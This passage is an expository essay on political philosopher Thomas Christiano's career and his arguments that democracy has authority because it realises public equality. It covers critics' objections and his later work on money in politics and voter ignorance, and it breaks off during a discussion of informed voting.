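# Thomas Christiano: A Philosopher of Democratic Authority and the Path to Writing on Algorithms

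## Education, academic posts and editorial work, 1975 to 2026

Thomas Christiano is a political philosopher at the University of Arizona who writes on democracy, equality, and justice within and between states. His main works are two books on democratic theory, *The Rule of the Many* (1996) and *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). His 2021 article "Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy" applies the same concerns to algorithms.

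In most of this writing, Christiano asks why anyone should obey a democratic decision they think is wrong. Suppose a legislature passes a tax law that a citizen, after careful thought, believes is unjust. Fear of a fine gives the citizen a reason to pay, but a robber's gun would give much the same sort of reason. Christiano wants to know whether the vote itself gives the citizen a duty to pay.

### Authority, and what makes democracy valuable

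The legislature would need what philosophers call authority here. *Authority* (2004), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Christiano now writes with the philosopher Stefan Sciaraffa, starts with states that merely hold power. A state has *de facto* authority if it keeps public order and people generally obey it, because many of them believe it has a right to rule. When political philosophers ask whether a state is legitimate, they usually mean whether it really has that right. Social scientists in the tradition of Max Weber often call a state legitimate simply because its citizens accept it.

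Philosophers also disagree about how much authority a legitimate state has. Some take legitimacy to mean only that the state may issue orders and enforce them, whether or not anyone has a duty to comply. Others take it to mean that the state can create duties, so that when the legislature sets a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, drivers acquire a moral duty to obey it. The most demanding view adds that the state has a right to rule and that citizens' duties to obey correspond to that right. Christiano defends a view of this kind for democratic assemblies.

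A duty to obey an order comes from who gave it and how, not from the merits of what they ordered. Philosophers call such reasons content-independent. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz added that an authoritative order also excludes some of the reasons a person would otherwise weigh. An employee whose manager assigns a task should stop asking whether another task would be more efficient, but may still refuse if the task is dangerous. Similarly, a citizen can still believe the tax law is unjust and campaign against it, but should not treat that belief as settling whether to pay.

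In *Democracy*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christiano and his frequent co-author Sameer Bajaj point out that someone can prefer democracy to dictatorship and still deny that democratic laws bind anybody. They divide the reasons for preferring democracy into instrumental and intrinsic ones. Instrumental arguments are based on democracy's results. John Stuart Mill thought that sharing out power forces rulers to consider more people's interests, and Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Intrinsic arguments are based on the value of the method itself, for example that an equal vote is a fair way to settle a disagreement, whatever the outcome.

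The instrumental argument that bears most directly on obedience is a piece of eighteenth-century mathematics, Condorcet's jury theorem. Assume that each voter is more likely than not to pick the better of two options, votes sincerely, and judges independently of the others. Then the chance that the majority is right climbs towards certainty as the electorate grows. With 10,000 voters who are each right 51 percent of the time, the expected number of correct votes is 5,100 and the standard deviation is about 50. The majority therefore errs only when the count falls two standard deviations short, and it gets the answer right about 97.7 percent of the time. (Christiano and Bajaj print 99.97 percent, a figure that fits an electorate of nearly 30,000. The slip does not affect their argument.)

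They doubt that real voters meet the assumptions, since people persuade one another, belong to groups with different information and have strong ideological biases. They also object that if the theorem did apply, people on the losing side would have excellent evidence that they were mistaken, and so ought to change their minds as well as comply. That would leave no room for loyal opposition, in which citizens obey a decision while still disagreeing with it.

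Intrinsic arguments avoid this result, but they also have critics. Richard Arneson holds that power over other people must be justified in terms of those people's rights and interests, so democracy can be justified only by its outcomes. Christiano uses both intrinsic and instrumental arguments. His intrinsic argument, which the two books develop, is that democracy treats citizens as equals in a way they can all see.

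### From Louvain to Arizona

According to *Curriculum Vitae* (Christiano, 2024), Christiano studied philosophy for two years at the Université Catholique de Louvain in Belgium, starting in 1975. Christiano then earned a BA from the State University of New York at Buffalo in 1980, an MA from the University of Chicago in 1981 and a doctorate from the University of Illinois at Chicago in April 1988. Richard Kraut, a scholar of ancient Greek philosophy, supervised the dissertation, *Democracy and Equality*, whose title also describes much of what Christiano has published since.

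Christiano spent one year of the doctorate, from July 1986 to June 1987, as a visiting research fellow at the University of Chicago's Center for Ethics, Rationality, and Society. The social theorist Jon Elster, known for work on rational choice, directed the center. Rational choice is the study of how people act when they pursue their aims efficiently. Christiano continued to work on the subject, though the dates alone don't show how the year influenced that work. Christiano published a chapter on social choice and democracy in 1993 and an article in *Ethics* in 2004 on whether rational choice theory defeats itself when people use it as a guide to how they ought to act. A course called "Democracy & Social Choice" was still on Christiano's teaching list in autumn 2025.

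Social choice theory studies rules for turning many individuals' preferences into one collective ranking. Its best-known results show that no rule can do this for every possible set of preferences while meeting a few reasonable-looking conditions. The political scientist William Riker concluded from these results that democratic procedures cannot be intrinsically fair, so anyone who thinks voting is fair in itself needs to answer his argument.

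After a year as a lecturer at the University of Texas at Austin and two as a Mellon postdoctoral fellow back at Chicago, Christiano joined Arizona as an assistant professor in August 1990. Christiano published two articles that year, one on political equality and one on freedom, consensus and equality in collective decisions. *The Rule of the Many* was published in 1996, and Christiano was promoted to associate professor that August. Christiano became associate professor of philosophy and law in September 2000 and has been professor of philosophy and law since July 2004. Christiano has also taught jurisprudence in the law school and has co-directed its Center for Law, Social Science and Philosophy since 2014.

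A few of Christiano's many fellowships visibly influenced the work. The National Endowment for the Humanities funded a summer of work on democratic institutions in 1992, four years before the first book. In 1993–94 Christiano was a fellow of Arizona's Udall Center, a public policy institute, and its autumn 1994 report included an essay by Christiano on whether democratic communication among equals makes sense. A longer connection with the Institute for Advanced Study in Toulouse lasted until 2020 and brought regular contact with economists. Christiano organised three conferences there, on fairness and markets, on the philosophical foundations of law and economics, and, by video in 2020, on knowledge and power in democracy. Christiano also began giving talks on algorithms in this period.

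### Two departments

Christiano became head of Arizona's Philosophy department in January 2022 and took a second post in July 2023 as interim head of the department of Political Economy and Moral Science (PEMS). In a review prepared for the 2019 financial year, the Freedom Center, a research centre at Arizona, described PEMS as recently established and named the philosopher Gerald Gaus as its head.

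Christiano probably now heads both the Philosophy and PEMS departments at the University of Arizona. The Philosophy site listed him as "Department Head" in May 2026, and his profile on the PEMS site gave the same title in July, without the word "interim". Neither listing names the department, though, so both could refer to a single headship. The PEMS post is the less certain of the two because it began as temporary.

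Christiano has also directed the Freedom Center's research seminar, according to the centre's *Thomas Christiano*. This is a slightly surprising role for a theorist of equality, because the centre exists to make a moral case for liberty. Its founding director, David Schmidtz, belongs to what it calls the "Arizona School" of political philosophy. But the centre also seeks philosophers who know economics, and Christiano has worked on markets, wages and contracts.

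### The journal

Gaus and Jon Riley of Tulane University founded *Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, a journal for work that uses the methods of all three subjects. Its first issue came out in 2002. Christiano, Riley and Williams (2023), in *A Farewell Editorial*, recall that Christiano and Andrew Williams were associate editors from that issue. Christiano became a co-editor in 2011.

Christiano was the principal organiser of the journal's conferences in New Orleans, held in March in most years. Their subjects included international institutions, exploitation, climate change, economic inequality, and race and racism. At least one conference contributed directly to his writing. The 2012 meeting was about exploitation, and he introduced a symposium on the subject in the journal in 2013 and published "What is Wrongful Exploitation?" in 2015.

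The co-editorship ended in 2023 or 2024, depending on the source. In a farewell editorial in November 2023 (volume 22, issue 4), Christiano and colleagues announced that Avia Pasternak, Ryan Pevnick and David Wiens had agreed to take over. A two-page item by Pasternak, Pevnick and Wiens (2023) comes directly after it. In his CV of March 2024, Christiano dates the post from 2011 to 2024. The outgoing editors may have kept some duties into the new year, but there is no explanation for the difference in either document. The editorial is mostly thanks, and the three outgoing editors say they will not use it to give opinions about the journal's past or future.

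### The encyclopedia entries

Many students first encounter Christiano through two entries in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, a free online reference work whose authors revise their entries over the years. The entry on authority began in July 2004 as *Political Authority*, and Christiano and Sciaraffa published the current revision on 7 October 2025. The other entry began in 2006 as *Democracy* and covered four issues. Christiano and Bajaj rewrote it in 2021, at about 15,000 words. The encyclopedia's *New in this Archive* log records a further revision on 18 June 2024, which the editors credit to a reader, Walter Horn, who had noticed gaps.

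The democracy entry, by Christiano and Bajaj, now covers seven issues: the definition of democracy, its justification, its authority, how much a large society can reasonably ask of its citizens, representation, social choice theory, and who should belong to the group that decides. They define democracy as a method of group decision with some kind of equality at an essential stage. The definition applies to families and firms as well as states, and it deliberately leaves open whether democracy is desirable in any of them.

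The authority entry surveys rival accounts of why a state might have a right to obedience, with a supplement on international institutions. The entry starts with consent theory. If people are by nature free and equal, as John Locke held, then only their own agreement can put them under anyone's command. Hardly anyone has agreed, so Locke argued that people can consent tacitly by staying in the country. David Hume replied with the case of a man carried aboard a ship without any say in it. The man stays on board because he would otherwise have to jump into the sea, and nobody would take that as consent to the captain's rule.

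Consent theory also lets people withhold agreement from a just state for bad reasons, or for none. Other philosophers therefore base a state's authority on the urgent ends it serves, such as security or a system of justice. A. John Simmons, who defends the consent view, replies that Amnesty International does a great deal of good but cannot demand dues from people who never joined, and asks why a state should be different. Defenders of the second view answer that a charity may promote justice, but a state also fixes the rules of property and exchange that determine what people justly owe each other, so nobody can treat their neighbours justly while ignoring those rules.

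On Raz's theory, one party normally has authority over another if the second will act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following the first party's directives than by using their own judgment. Christiano's counterexample adapts a story by Bernard Williams. The Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory, and George accepts because any other candidate would run it better. By doing as the Nazis direct, George slows their weapons programme, so they seem to have authority over George under Raz's test, which is absurd. Nathan Adams has proposed also requiring the party giving orders to be trustworthy and to take responsibility for its power. Christiano and Sciaraffa find this inadequate and suggest that a relation of authority must be part of a minimally just system of cooperation, which the Nazi state was not.

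Passages like this one make the entry an argument as well as a survey. Christiano and Sciaraffa present consent theory as giving too much weight to each person's opinion, and Raz's theory and similar ones as giving too little. John Rawls sought a middle way by requiring that society's basic principles be acceptable to all reasonable citizens. Christiano and Sciaraffa object that citizens disagree about those principles too. Citizens who think people should receive what they deserve lose as much under institutions that ignore desert as their opponents would under institutions based on it.

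Christiano's own view, the democratic account, is the other middle way. It holds that people who share a society disagree about how to run it, and that giving everyone an equal say is the fair way to decide. The citizen who refuses to pay the unjust tax therefore claims a right to decide that overrides everyone else's equal right.

An obvious difficulty is that one refusal has almost no effect on a legal system. Christiano and Sciaraffa reply that people can have a duty to do their part in a collective effort even when it makes no difference, provided the effort is necessary and its end is morally urgent. Arneson and Steven Wall raise a different doubt. The account gives visible equality priority over every other principle of justice that the outvoted citizen might hold, and they ask why being able to see that one is treated justly should matter so much.

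## Why democracy has authority: the books of 1996 and 2008

In *The Rule of the Many*, Christiano starts from the premise, which few democrats would reject, that a society should give equal consideration to the interests of all its citizens. Those interests conflict, and no set of laws will satisfy them all. Christiano argues that anyone designing political institutions must take into account both this conflict and citizens' claim to equal consideration.

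Modern states add a difficulty that goes back to Plato, who thought that governing well requires a division of labour that democracy rules out. Christiano wanted a role for citizens that kept them "in the driver's seat" without taking over their working and family lives. He restated his answer in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015), a set of replies to critics. Citizens choose society's aims, and legislators, officials and experts work out how to achieve them. The aims have to be fairly definite, and citizens must also decide how much of one they would give up for another. In trade policy, for example, voters might decide how much more they would pay for goods to protect jobs in declining regions. Economists and legislators would then work out whether a tariff would protect those jobs.

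Christiano doesn't let experts choose the aims as well, because people disagree about basic values and no public standard identifies who understands them best. A citizen may think a neighbour has better moral judgment and listen to her. But if the state gave the neighbour extra power, it would publicly favour some people's interests over others'.

The Bleeding Heart Libertarians blog post *values only voting* (2017) presented this scheme as a limit on what voters may vote on, given Christiano's view that typical citizens cannot judge the means. This understates the citizens' role, since they also settle the trade-offs. But a voter who doesn't know what a tariff does will struggle to say what she would give up for one, so the line between aims and means is less clear than the scheme requires.

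Christiano conceded a point to another critic, Snježana Prijić-Samaržija. He had required only that the specialists actually pursue the aims citizens choose, and she pointed out that citizens might never learn what became of those aims. Christiano now accepts that citizens need reasonable confidence that the system is working, and some way to respond when it isn't. He thinks they can have this confidence without becoming experts if rival parties and the scientific community object publicly when a party relies on bad science.

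Representatives have more power than the people who elect them, which seems to conflict with Christiano's egalitarianism. He replies that direct democracy would give everyone an equal share of very little control, because a society that made no use of specialists would make decisions very ineffectively. With representatives, even the least powerful citizen probably has more control than that. He holds that an unequal distribution is more just than an equal one if it leaves everyone with more.

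### From equal interests to an equal say

In *The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano builds a longer argument on the same egalitarian starting point. Everyone's well-being matters equally, so a just society advances its members' interests equally.

People cannot do this just by following their own ideas of justice. As David Lefkowitz explains in a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Christiano thinks the state has to settle, for practical purposes, what justice requires. Principles of justice often leave the details open, and people need common rules to coordinate what they do. This raises the question of who should make those rules.

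Christiano's answer depends on what he calls the facts of judgment. People differ in their talents and surroundings, make mistakes, and tend to understand their own interests better than other people's and to give their own more weight. So even citizens who sincerely want to advance everyone's interests equally will disagree about which laws would do it.

Under these conditions, each person has three interests in having their judgment count. The first is in correcting for other people's bias, since laws made without someone's input tend to neglect that person's interests, even if the lawmakers mean well. The second is in being at home in the world, which means living in a society that makes sense to them and where they feel they have a place. The third is in having others treat them as a person of equal moral standing. Christiano counts these interests as fundamental because people who cannot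 satisfy them are unlikely to do well in the rest of their lives.

From here he reaches the principle of public equality, that a society must treat its members as equals in a way each of them can see. The content of the laws usually can't provide this. Suppose a legislature adopts a school funding formula that it believes treats all children equally, but rural parents believe it favours the cities. Those parents can still see that their votes counted as much as anyone else's and that they can campaign to change the formula. Christiano concludes that when a group must make binding decisions amid disagreement, only democratic decision-making realises public equality.

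The same interests support liberal rights, such as freedom of conscience and association. A majority that imposed its religion would be acting on its own biased view, and the minority would hardly be at home in the resulting society. C.L. Ten (2011) explains in *The Limits of Democratic Authority* that Christiano compares people's interests in pairs, so a large majority's smaller interests can't add up to outweigh one dissenter's right. One person's interest in free conscience outweighs any other single person's interest in suppressing it. Christiano adds an economic minimum because people need some resources to use their rights. Democracy, liberal rights and the minimum are together necessary and sufficient for public equality, and within that framework citizens may still argue for their controversial ideas of justice.

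### Extra votes and coin flips

David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, challenged the step from equal interests to equal votes in *On Christiano's The Constitution of Equality* (2009). He considered John Stuart Mill's proposal, which Britain followed for some years, to give some people extra votes for their better judgment. If the extra votes went only to white men, no one would believe that the state cared equally about everyone. But if they went to graduates because the government sincerely thought graduates were better at working out which laws serve everyone equally, other citizens could think the government was wrong without concluding that it cared less about non-graduates. Christiano needs them to draw that conclusion, because he objects that unequal votes publicly rank some people's interests below others'.

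Christiano replied in 2015 that people would dispute any test of competence along partisan lines. He argued that since everyone knows people's judgment leans towards their own interests, those who received fewer votes would have very good reason to suspect that their interests counted for less. He is probably right that graduates would misjudge the lives of people who left school at sixteen. But they could do so by honest mistake, so his reply doesn't refute Estlund's distinction between misjudging people's interests and caring less about them.

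Estlund also argued that equality alone cannot lead to democracy, because a coin flip gives everyone equal influence by giving them none. Christiano's book contains an answer: it makes no sense to want a good shared equally unless more of it is better, so equality already favours giving everyone as much as possible. Estlund offered a counterexample. Three friends who don't mind which film they see would happily choose at random, yet if they vote, each will insist on an equal vote. They care about equal influence without wanting more of it. Estlund granted that Christiano's whole theory rules out the coin flip, since it values power and well-being as well as their equal distribution, but he maintained that equality alone does not.

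Christiano had meanwhile written a companion essay on Estlund's own book, *Democratic Authority*. Estlund argues in the book that a coin flip is at least as fair as a majority vote, so democracy must have some advantage other than fairness, which he thinks is partly its tendency to make good decisions. By Estlund's account, Christiano thought it perverse to call a procedure fairer because it ignores what everybody wants. He also pointed out that someone has to draw up the options before the coin is flipped, and that a procedure that really ignored preferences would have to include every possible option. Christiano preferred to call a procedure fair if it responds only to the relevant features of people.

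Estlund replied that "fairer" does not mean "better". A parent who pays for her own child's cinema ticket and not the neighbour's has not used a fair procedure, but she has done nothing wrong. He also suggested that responding to relevant features is a standard for good outcomes. Christiano could accept Estlund's use of the word "fair", because his own case for voting rests on people's interests in having their judgment count, and a coin flip does not serve those interests whether or not it is fair.

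They also disagreed about Estlund's requirement that the state justify political power in terms acceptable to every reasonable point of view. Christiano objected, as he does to Rawls, that blocking a law can burden its supporters as much as passing it would burden its opponents. His example in the book is Julie, who wants a law requiring employers to hire strictly on qualifications. Estlund answered that such a law would coerce employers, whereas its absence coerces no one. In 2015 Christiano discussed opponents of stem cell research, who must contribute to a state that protects what they regard as murder. States collect taxes by force, so coercion doesn't distinguish the two sides as clearly as Estlund's treatment of Julie suggests.

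### When a democratic law has no authority

If democracy gets its authority from public equality, a democratic assembly can lose authority by violating that equality. Christiano distinguishes two ways a duty to obey can be defeated. A stronger duty may outweigh it, though it keeps some force, or something may undercut it, so that no such duty exists. He argues that when an assembly knowingly passes a law that clearly violates the core of democratic or liberal rights, it undercuts that law's authority. As Ten explains, the assembly keeps its authority over other matters. Citizens may still have practical reasons to obey the bad law, for instance if disobedience would weaken the legal system.

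Corey Brettschneider's *Judicial Review and Democratic Authority* (2011) defended the weighing view. He argued that a law retains some authority because a democratic legislature passed it, even when a court rightly strikes it down, and that judges should weigh this authority against the harm to equality. Similarly, someone who misses a coffee appointment to help at an accident has done the right thing but still owes her friend an apology.

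Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, answered with an example. In a country of ten million voters, a legislature forbids one citizen, who has done nothing wrong, to vote in an election or two. A court could plainly be justified in striking down this law. But if every democratic decision has weight, the court should let the law stand, because losing one or two votes that would almost certainly not have changed any result could hardly outweigh a decision by representatives whom all the voters had an equal chance to elect. Christiano can explain why the court may strike it down: the decision would have had authority only as an expression of the citizens' equality, and it has no weight because it openly denies that equality.

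Brettschneider could respond that openly demoting a citizen is much worse than depriving her of two votes. But if he gave every clear violation enough weight to override the law, weighing would never change the verdict in a clear case. His view would then differ from Christiano's mainly over whether the overridden law still has some claim on people. Brettschneider thinks it does, and that protesters who break an unjust law and accept their punishment show some respect for that law. Christiano sees their willingness to be punished as a sign of good faith and of respect for law in general. He adds that the laws Martin Luther King Jr. opposed did not have strong democratic credentials.

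Brettschneider also worried that Christiano was making democracy valuable only for its results, since a bad enough result removes its authority. Christiano replied that something can be valuable in itself but only under certain conditions. Pleasure, for example, is usually good in itself, but a sadist's pleasure may have no value. He agreed that society loses something when a court has to step in, because it would have been better for the legislature to decide properly, and a court's decision can never have the justice of an equal vote. These replies are enough to show that his position is consistent.

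Christiano's reply didn't discuss Brettschneider's example of economic policy. People reasonably disagree about whether a given policy leaves anyone below the economic minimum, and Brettschneider would have courts defer to the legislature in such cases. Christiano did say that judicial review is legitimate only if courts reliably strike down laws that violate public equality and uphold the rest, and he wasn't sure that American courts do. He also limits undercutting to clear violations, which suggests that he too would want courts to defer. If so, the economic minimum would limit legislatures only when a law clearly violates it.

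The minimum raises another problem, because a legislature usually fails to provide it by doing too little, so no single law is to blame. Christiano therefore says the failure weakens the assembly's authority generally. Ten asked why he singles out money when people also need a reasonable education to use their rights. If every such shortfall counted, far more unjust outcomes would reduce democratic authority than Christiano intends. His 2011 reply doesn't address this.

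Christiano's theory deals with persistent minorities, groups that almost never get their way even though everyone's vote counts equally. They arise when a society divides into blocs that share few interests, so one bloc can always win without compromise. Indigenous peoples are his main example, and his remedy is partial autonomy or a strong right to consultation. In the book he adds a minimum standard for outcomes, under which a society treats a group unjustly if it leaves the group's interests below some threshold. His critic Ten objected that this brings outcomes back into a theory that was supposed to value the procedure for its own sake. Ten also asked why grave injustice to migrants, or to criminals serving excessive sentences, shouldn't reduce a democracy's authority as well.

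Christiano answered that a persistent minority lacks any real means of affecting the law, which sets back the same three interests that justify giving people a vote. Other injustices, even major ones, leave authority intact unless they amount to public inequality. This is a better explanation than the book's threshold, but it changes the standard to whether each significant group has a minimum of *input*. He also put the consequence more strongly. According to his publisher's summary of the book, persistent minorities weaken democratic authority, while in 2011 he wrote that they undercut it.

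Ten's final suggestion was that a society might do better to postpone democracy if every available version would produce very unjust results. Christiano accepts that this could be true in principle, but he cites studies finding that robust democracies, with high participation and real competition, protect basic rights better than authoritarian states do. He also doubts that handing power to an even smaller minority would reliably stop a majority from abusing it.

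### Who shares a common world

An equal say makes most sense among people with roughly equal stakes in a decision. Christiano therefore applies his argument to what he calls a common world, a group in which nearly all of each person's fundamental interests are connected with nearly all of everyone else's. He thinks modern states have often created such groups by bringing their populations under one system of law, education and public services.

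Lefkowitz, writing in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, doubted that the argument could be limited to people within a single state. Foreigners also suffer from the biases of powerful states and may feel that those states regard them as inferior. He asked why someone whose prospects are deeply shaped by other people's decisions can claim a say only if nearly all of that person's interests are connected with theirs. He thought that Christiano's premises, which are about people in general, pointed towards a global liberal-democratic state.

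Christiano accepted much of this in a 2011 reply to a different critic, Cindy Holder. He wrote that borders have no ultimate moral significance and that the final goal should be a global political community. For now, he thought it would be deeply unwise to risk the limited justice that existing states have achieved, and that foreigners should have their say through fair negotiation between representative governments. He also wrote that a common world is sufficient but not necessary for democracy to be intrinsically just. Its boundaries are fuzzy, but he estimated that in many countries it includes 80 to 90 percent of the population. These are sensible but mostly practical reasons for keeping national democracies. Lefkowitz's question about principle remains unanswered, because Christiano doesn't say how much interdependence short of a common world would entitle someone to a vote.

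Holder (2011), in *Democratic Authority From the Outside Looking In*, asked about people whom a state has forced into a common world. She teaches at the University of Victoria, on Saanich First Nations territory in British Columbia. These communities governed their land long before Canada existed, and Canadian governments deliberately tied their affairs to those of settlers. Canada outlawed the potlatch, a ceremony central to communal life, in the province and took children from their families. Holder accepts that building on Saanich land now affects her own interests. But she thinks a Saanich resident could fairly reply that the Saanich did not create that connection and shouldn't have to give her a say because of it. Calling them a persistent minority assumes that settlers were entitled to a vote on Saanich land.

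Christiano agreed that conquest violates public equality and that the injustice continues. He argued that autonomy and consultation, which he already recommended for persistent minorities, largely match the remedies in international law. He also thought that replacing unjust treatment with just treatment should come before righting past wrongs. But he admitted that he had no account of how to right those wrongs, and he didn't explain why settlers should have an equal say over the land at all, which leaves Holder's objection unanswered.

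### Does respect require obedience?

Christiano argued that citizens have a duty to obey democratic decisions in an article, *The authority of democracy* (2004), and developed the argument in his 2008 book. As Daniel Viehoff reconstructs the argument in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (2014), citizens show each other equal respect by treating one another's votes as binding. Viehoff denied that this establishes a duty to obey, even if democracy is the right way to decide and everyone concerned belongs to the group making the decision. He asked what is valuable about a person's judgment, and whether obeying it is the right way to respond to that value.

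If the value lies in the capacity to judge, respecting that capacity means protecting and developing it, through free speech and perhaps a vote. This doesn't yet establish a duty to do what others voted for. The duty also can't rest on respecting the majority's judgment as correct, because it matters most to people who think the majority is wrong. The remaining possibility is autonomy, a person's control over her own life. Viehoff compared what each citizen gains and loses if everyone must obey. She gains a tiny share of control over millions of other people and gives up a large share of control over herself, which is a bad trade if the only aim is autonomy.

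Viehoff's argument is strong against the claim that respect for judgment alone creates the duty to obey. But he set aside the interests Christiano cites in correcting for bias and in being at home in the world, because he thought they had little to do with equality. The interest in correcting for bias seems closely tied to equality. A citizen who disobeys whenever she finds a law unjust relies on a judgment that probably leans towards her own interests, and the people she affects cannot correct it. Christiano could use this to defend the duty. He would still have to show that it holds when the dissenter is right, since Viehoff points out that everyone could consistently follow a rule of obeying democratic decisions except when they really are unjust.

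Viehoff thinks democratic decisions do have authority, but for another reason. Friends and spouses who relate as equals don't use their greater wealth or strength to get their way. Fellow citizens need common rules but disagree about what those rules should be. By obeying a decision in which everyone had an equal say, they can settle on rules without letting the more powerful dictate them.

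## From money and voter ignorance to algorithms, 2010 to 2020

In his two books, Christiano argued that citizens should have an equal say. From about 2010 he wrote more about what they need in order to use it. Two people with one vote each hardly have an equal say if one can pay for a national advertising campaign, or if only one knows what the parties plan to do.

### Four ways money shapes politics

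"Money in Politics" (2012), a chapter in the *Oxford Handbook of Political Philosophy*, covers four ways spending can affect a democracy. The abstract, in the University of Arizona's *Thomas D Christiano*, links each to a part of the democratic process. People can trade money for votes on laws and policies. Donors can act as gatekeepers to the political agenda, for instance when a candidate none of them likes can't afford to run. People can also spend money to influence the opinions of the public and of legislators. Finally, money is an independent political power, because its owners' economic decisions can make a policy fail. Christiano discusses the corruption, inefficiency, distorted deliberation and political inequality that can result.

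He had written about the independent power of money in "The Uneasy Relationship between Democracy and Capital" (2010). Suppose voters elect a government that promises cleaner rivers, and a chemical company responds to the new standards by moving its plants abroad. The company has obeyed the law, but it has helped defeat a policy that citizens chose as equals. Christiano argues that private firms have a duty, beyond complying with the law, to cooperate with a democratic assembly in pursuing its aims, even at some cost to their profits. He accepts that this duty has limits.

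Spending to influence opinion comes closest to Christiano's later worry about algorithms. Advertising takes away nobody's vote, and limiting it would restrict free expression. Christiano recognises in the chapter that free expression can conflict with political equality. How much power an advertiser gains depends on how well the audience can judge the message. Christiano studied what voters know for much of the following decade.

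### Downs and the uninformed voter

The economist Anthony Downs gave the standard explanation of voter ignorance in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). On his account, people gather information until the next piece is worth no more to them than what they would give up to get it, such as an hour with their children. They stop well short of knowing everything, and Downs calls the remaining ignorance rational.

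In politics the benefit of being informed is usually tiny. Suppose the better party would be worth $1,000 to a voter, and her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. Learning which party is better is then worth at most a hundredth of a cent to her. Sixty years of American surveys seem to fit the prediction that voters will often be poorly informed. Christiano (2019) reports in *Democracy, Participation, and Information* that between 30 and 60 percent of people get basic questions about politics wrong.

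Downs also explained why some people know much more than others. Someone who knows nothing about a subject can't tell whether learning more would be worthwhile, so people have to start from what Downs called free information. They pick this up at school, at work or in conversation, without seeking it for political purposes. A lawyer learns about legislation, and a business owner about taxes and regulation, because their jobs require it. A dishwasher learns far less about government at work, and talking to friends and relatives who do similar work won't make up the difference.

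Free information also helps people choose good shortcuts, such as following a party, a newspaper or a well-informed friend. Downs expected better-off people to be better informed, and politicians to take more notice of them as a result. He concluded that political power would be unequal in any society with a modern division of labour. Christiano cites research by Larry Bartels and Martin Gilens which found that American politicians do respond more to the affluent.

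Downs's conclusion is a problem for Christiano's theory, in which citizens choose society's aims and need reasonable confidence that the government is pursuing those aims. That confidence requires some knowledge, and Downs gives a reason to expect that some citizens will know more than others.

Some critics object to calling voters' ignorance rational. As Gibbons explains in *Political Ignorance is Both Rational and Radical*, they think most people never consider acquiring political information, so their ignorance is inadvertent and not a response to incentives. Downs's theory allows for some of this, since a person with very little free information may not notice what she is missing.

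### Should the informed rule?

In his reply to a 2015 symposium on his book *Democracy and Political Ignorance*, the legal scholar Ilya Somin argued that the best way to deal with voters' ignorance is to limit and decentralise government.

In *Against Democracy*, the philosopher Jason Brennan makes the more radical proposal of epistocracy, or rule by those who know more. He divides citizens into "hobbits", who know almost nothing about politics, and "hooligans", who know more but use it as partisans and won't listen to the other side. He argues that people have a right to competent government, which neither group can provide. He thinks public discussion often makes matters worse, because it can increase people's biases and turn potential friends into enemies. As Somin points out on The Volokh Conspiracy, epistocracy need not mean rule by a small elite, because Brennan suggests various ways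 of giving knowledgeable voters more power.

In his 2017 review of *Against Democracy* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Christiano denies that people's poor answers on surveys show that they make poor decisions. Few people know what is in their toothpaste or how their car works, but they get by because they rely on people who do. Voters can likewise follow friends and opinion leaders, and other informed people warn them when those guides prove unreliable. He had made a similar argument against Ilya Somin in "Voter Ignorance Is Not Necessarily a Problem" (2015). In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's "Critical Review symposium on Ilya Somin on democratic ignorance" (2016), he describes individually ignorant voters as "small pieces of a large system that divides intellectual labor".

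Brennan answered in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *NDPR Discussion of Against Democracy* (2017) that researchers who study shortcuts vindicate democracy only by setting very low standards or generalising from contentious examples. Christiano thinks the quality of shortcuts depends on whether people belong to reliable networks, so the comparison with toothpaste shows only that ignorant voters could choose well. He uses the record of democracies to argue that they often do.

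Christiano writes that democracies do not go to war with one another and that groups tend to do better once they have the vote, and he adds these points to democracies' record on famine and basic rights. He cites the economic historian Gavin Wright, who found that African Americans and poor whites in the American South lost educational resources after states disenfranchised Black voters, and that soon after the Voting Rights Act of 1965 they regained much of what they had lost. This is better evidence than a comparison between rich democracies and poor dictatorships, which differ in many other ways. Given these gains, it would be surprising if the new voters had no idea which politicians served their interests.

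Brennan agreed that democracy has been the best government so far, but he thought an epistocracy might do better and that nobody had tried one. Christiano replied that the rulers of the Soviet Union and the People's Republic of China claimed to know their people's true interests. Nineteenth-century European states also kept power from workers and peasants, partly on the ground that the propertied classes were better educated. Those states had famines and violently suppressed workers' rights. One-party communism is a poor test of Brennan's proposals, since it didn't give knowledgeable voters more power in competitive elections. The limited franchise is a closer match, though Christiano admits those societies were at an earlier stage of development. These cases are a reason to distrust epistocracy, but they don't show how extra votes for the informed would work in a rich modern state.

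Christiano's review did criticise Brennan's arguments against the intrinsic value of democracy, although Brennan wrote that it did not seem to. Christiano applied his argument about unequal votes to the less informed, and added that they tend to be poorer, so epistocracy would take power from people who already have less. Brennan also cannot justify an epistocracy just by pointing to its better results if citizens would dispute which results were better.

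Christiano argued against a smaller state on the ground that buyers know as little about products as voters know about policies, so leaving more to markets would not solve the problem of ignorance. Somin could answer that a buyer who chooses badly usually suffers the consequences herself, so she has more reason to find good advice. In his review, Christiano responds to a similar argument from Brennan by pointing out that foolish economic decisions also hurt other people, as they did in the financial crisis. That is true, but voters still have less reason than buyers to look for good advice.

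### Voters who do their share

In "The Basis of Political Equality" (2021), a chapter he had presented at a conference in April 2019, Christiano combined his case against the critics with what he calls a collaborative conception of participation. The 2019 article describes the motives behind it. Critics who rely on what he calls a crude version of Downs assume that voters care mostly about themselves and consider only what their own vote will achieve.

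An argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows that the value of becoming informed depends heavily on whether voters are self-interested. If the voter in the earlier example cares as much about each of 100 million fellow citizens as about herself, and the better party is worth $1,000 to each of them, finding out which party is better could be worth about $10,000 to her. If she cares a thousandth as much about each of them, it is worth about $10, which might be enough for her to vote but not to read a book on trade policy. Somin has calculated how much concern for others would lead people to vote but not study the issues.

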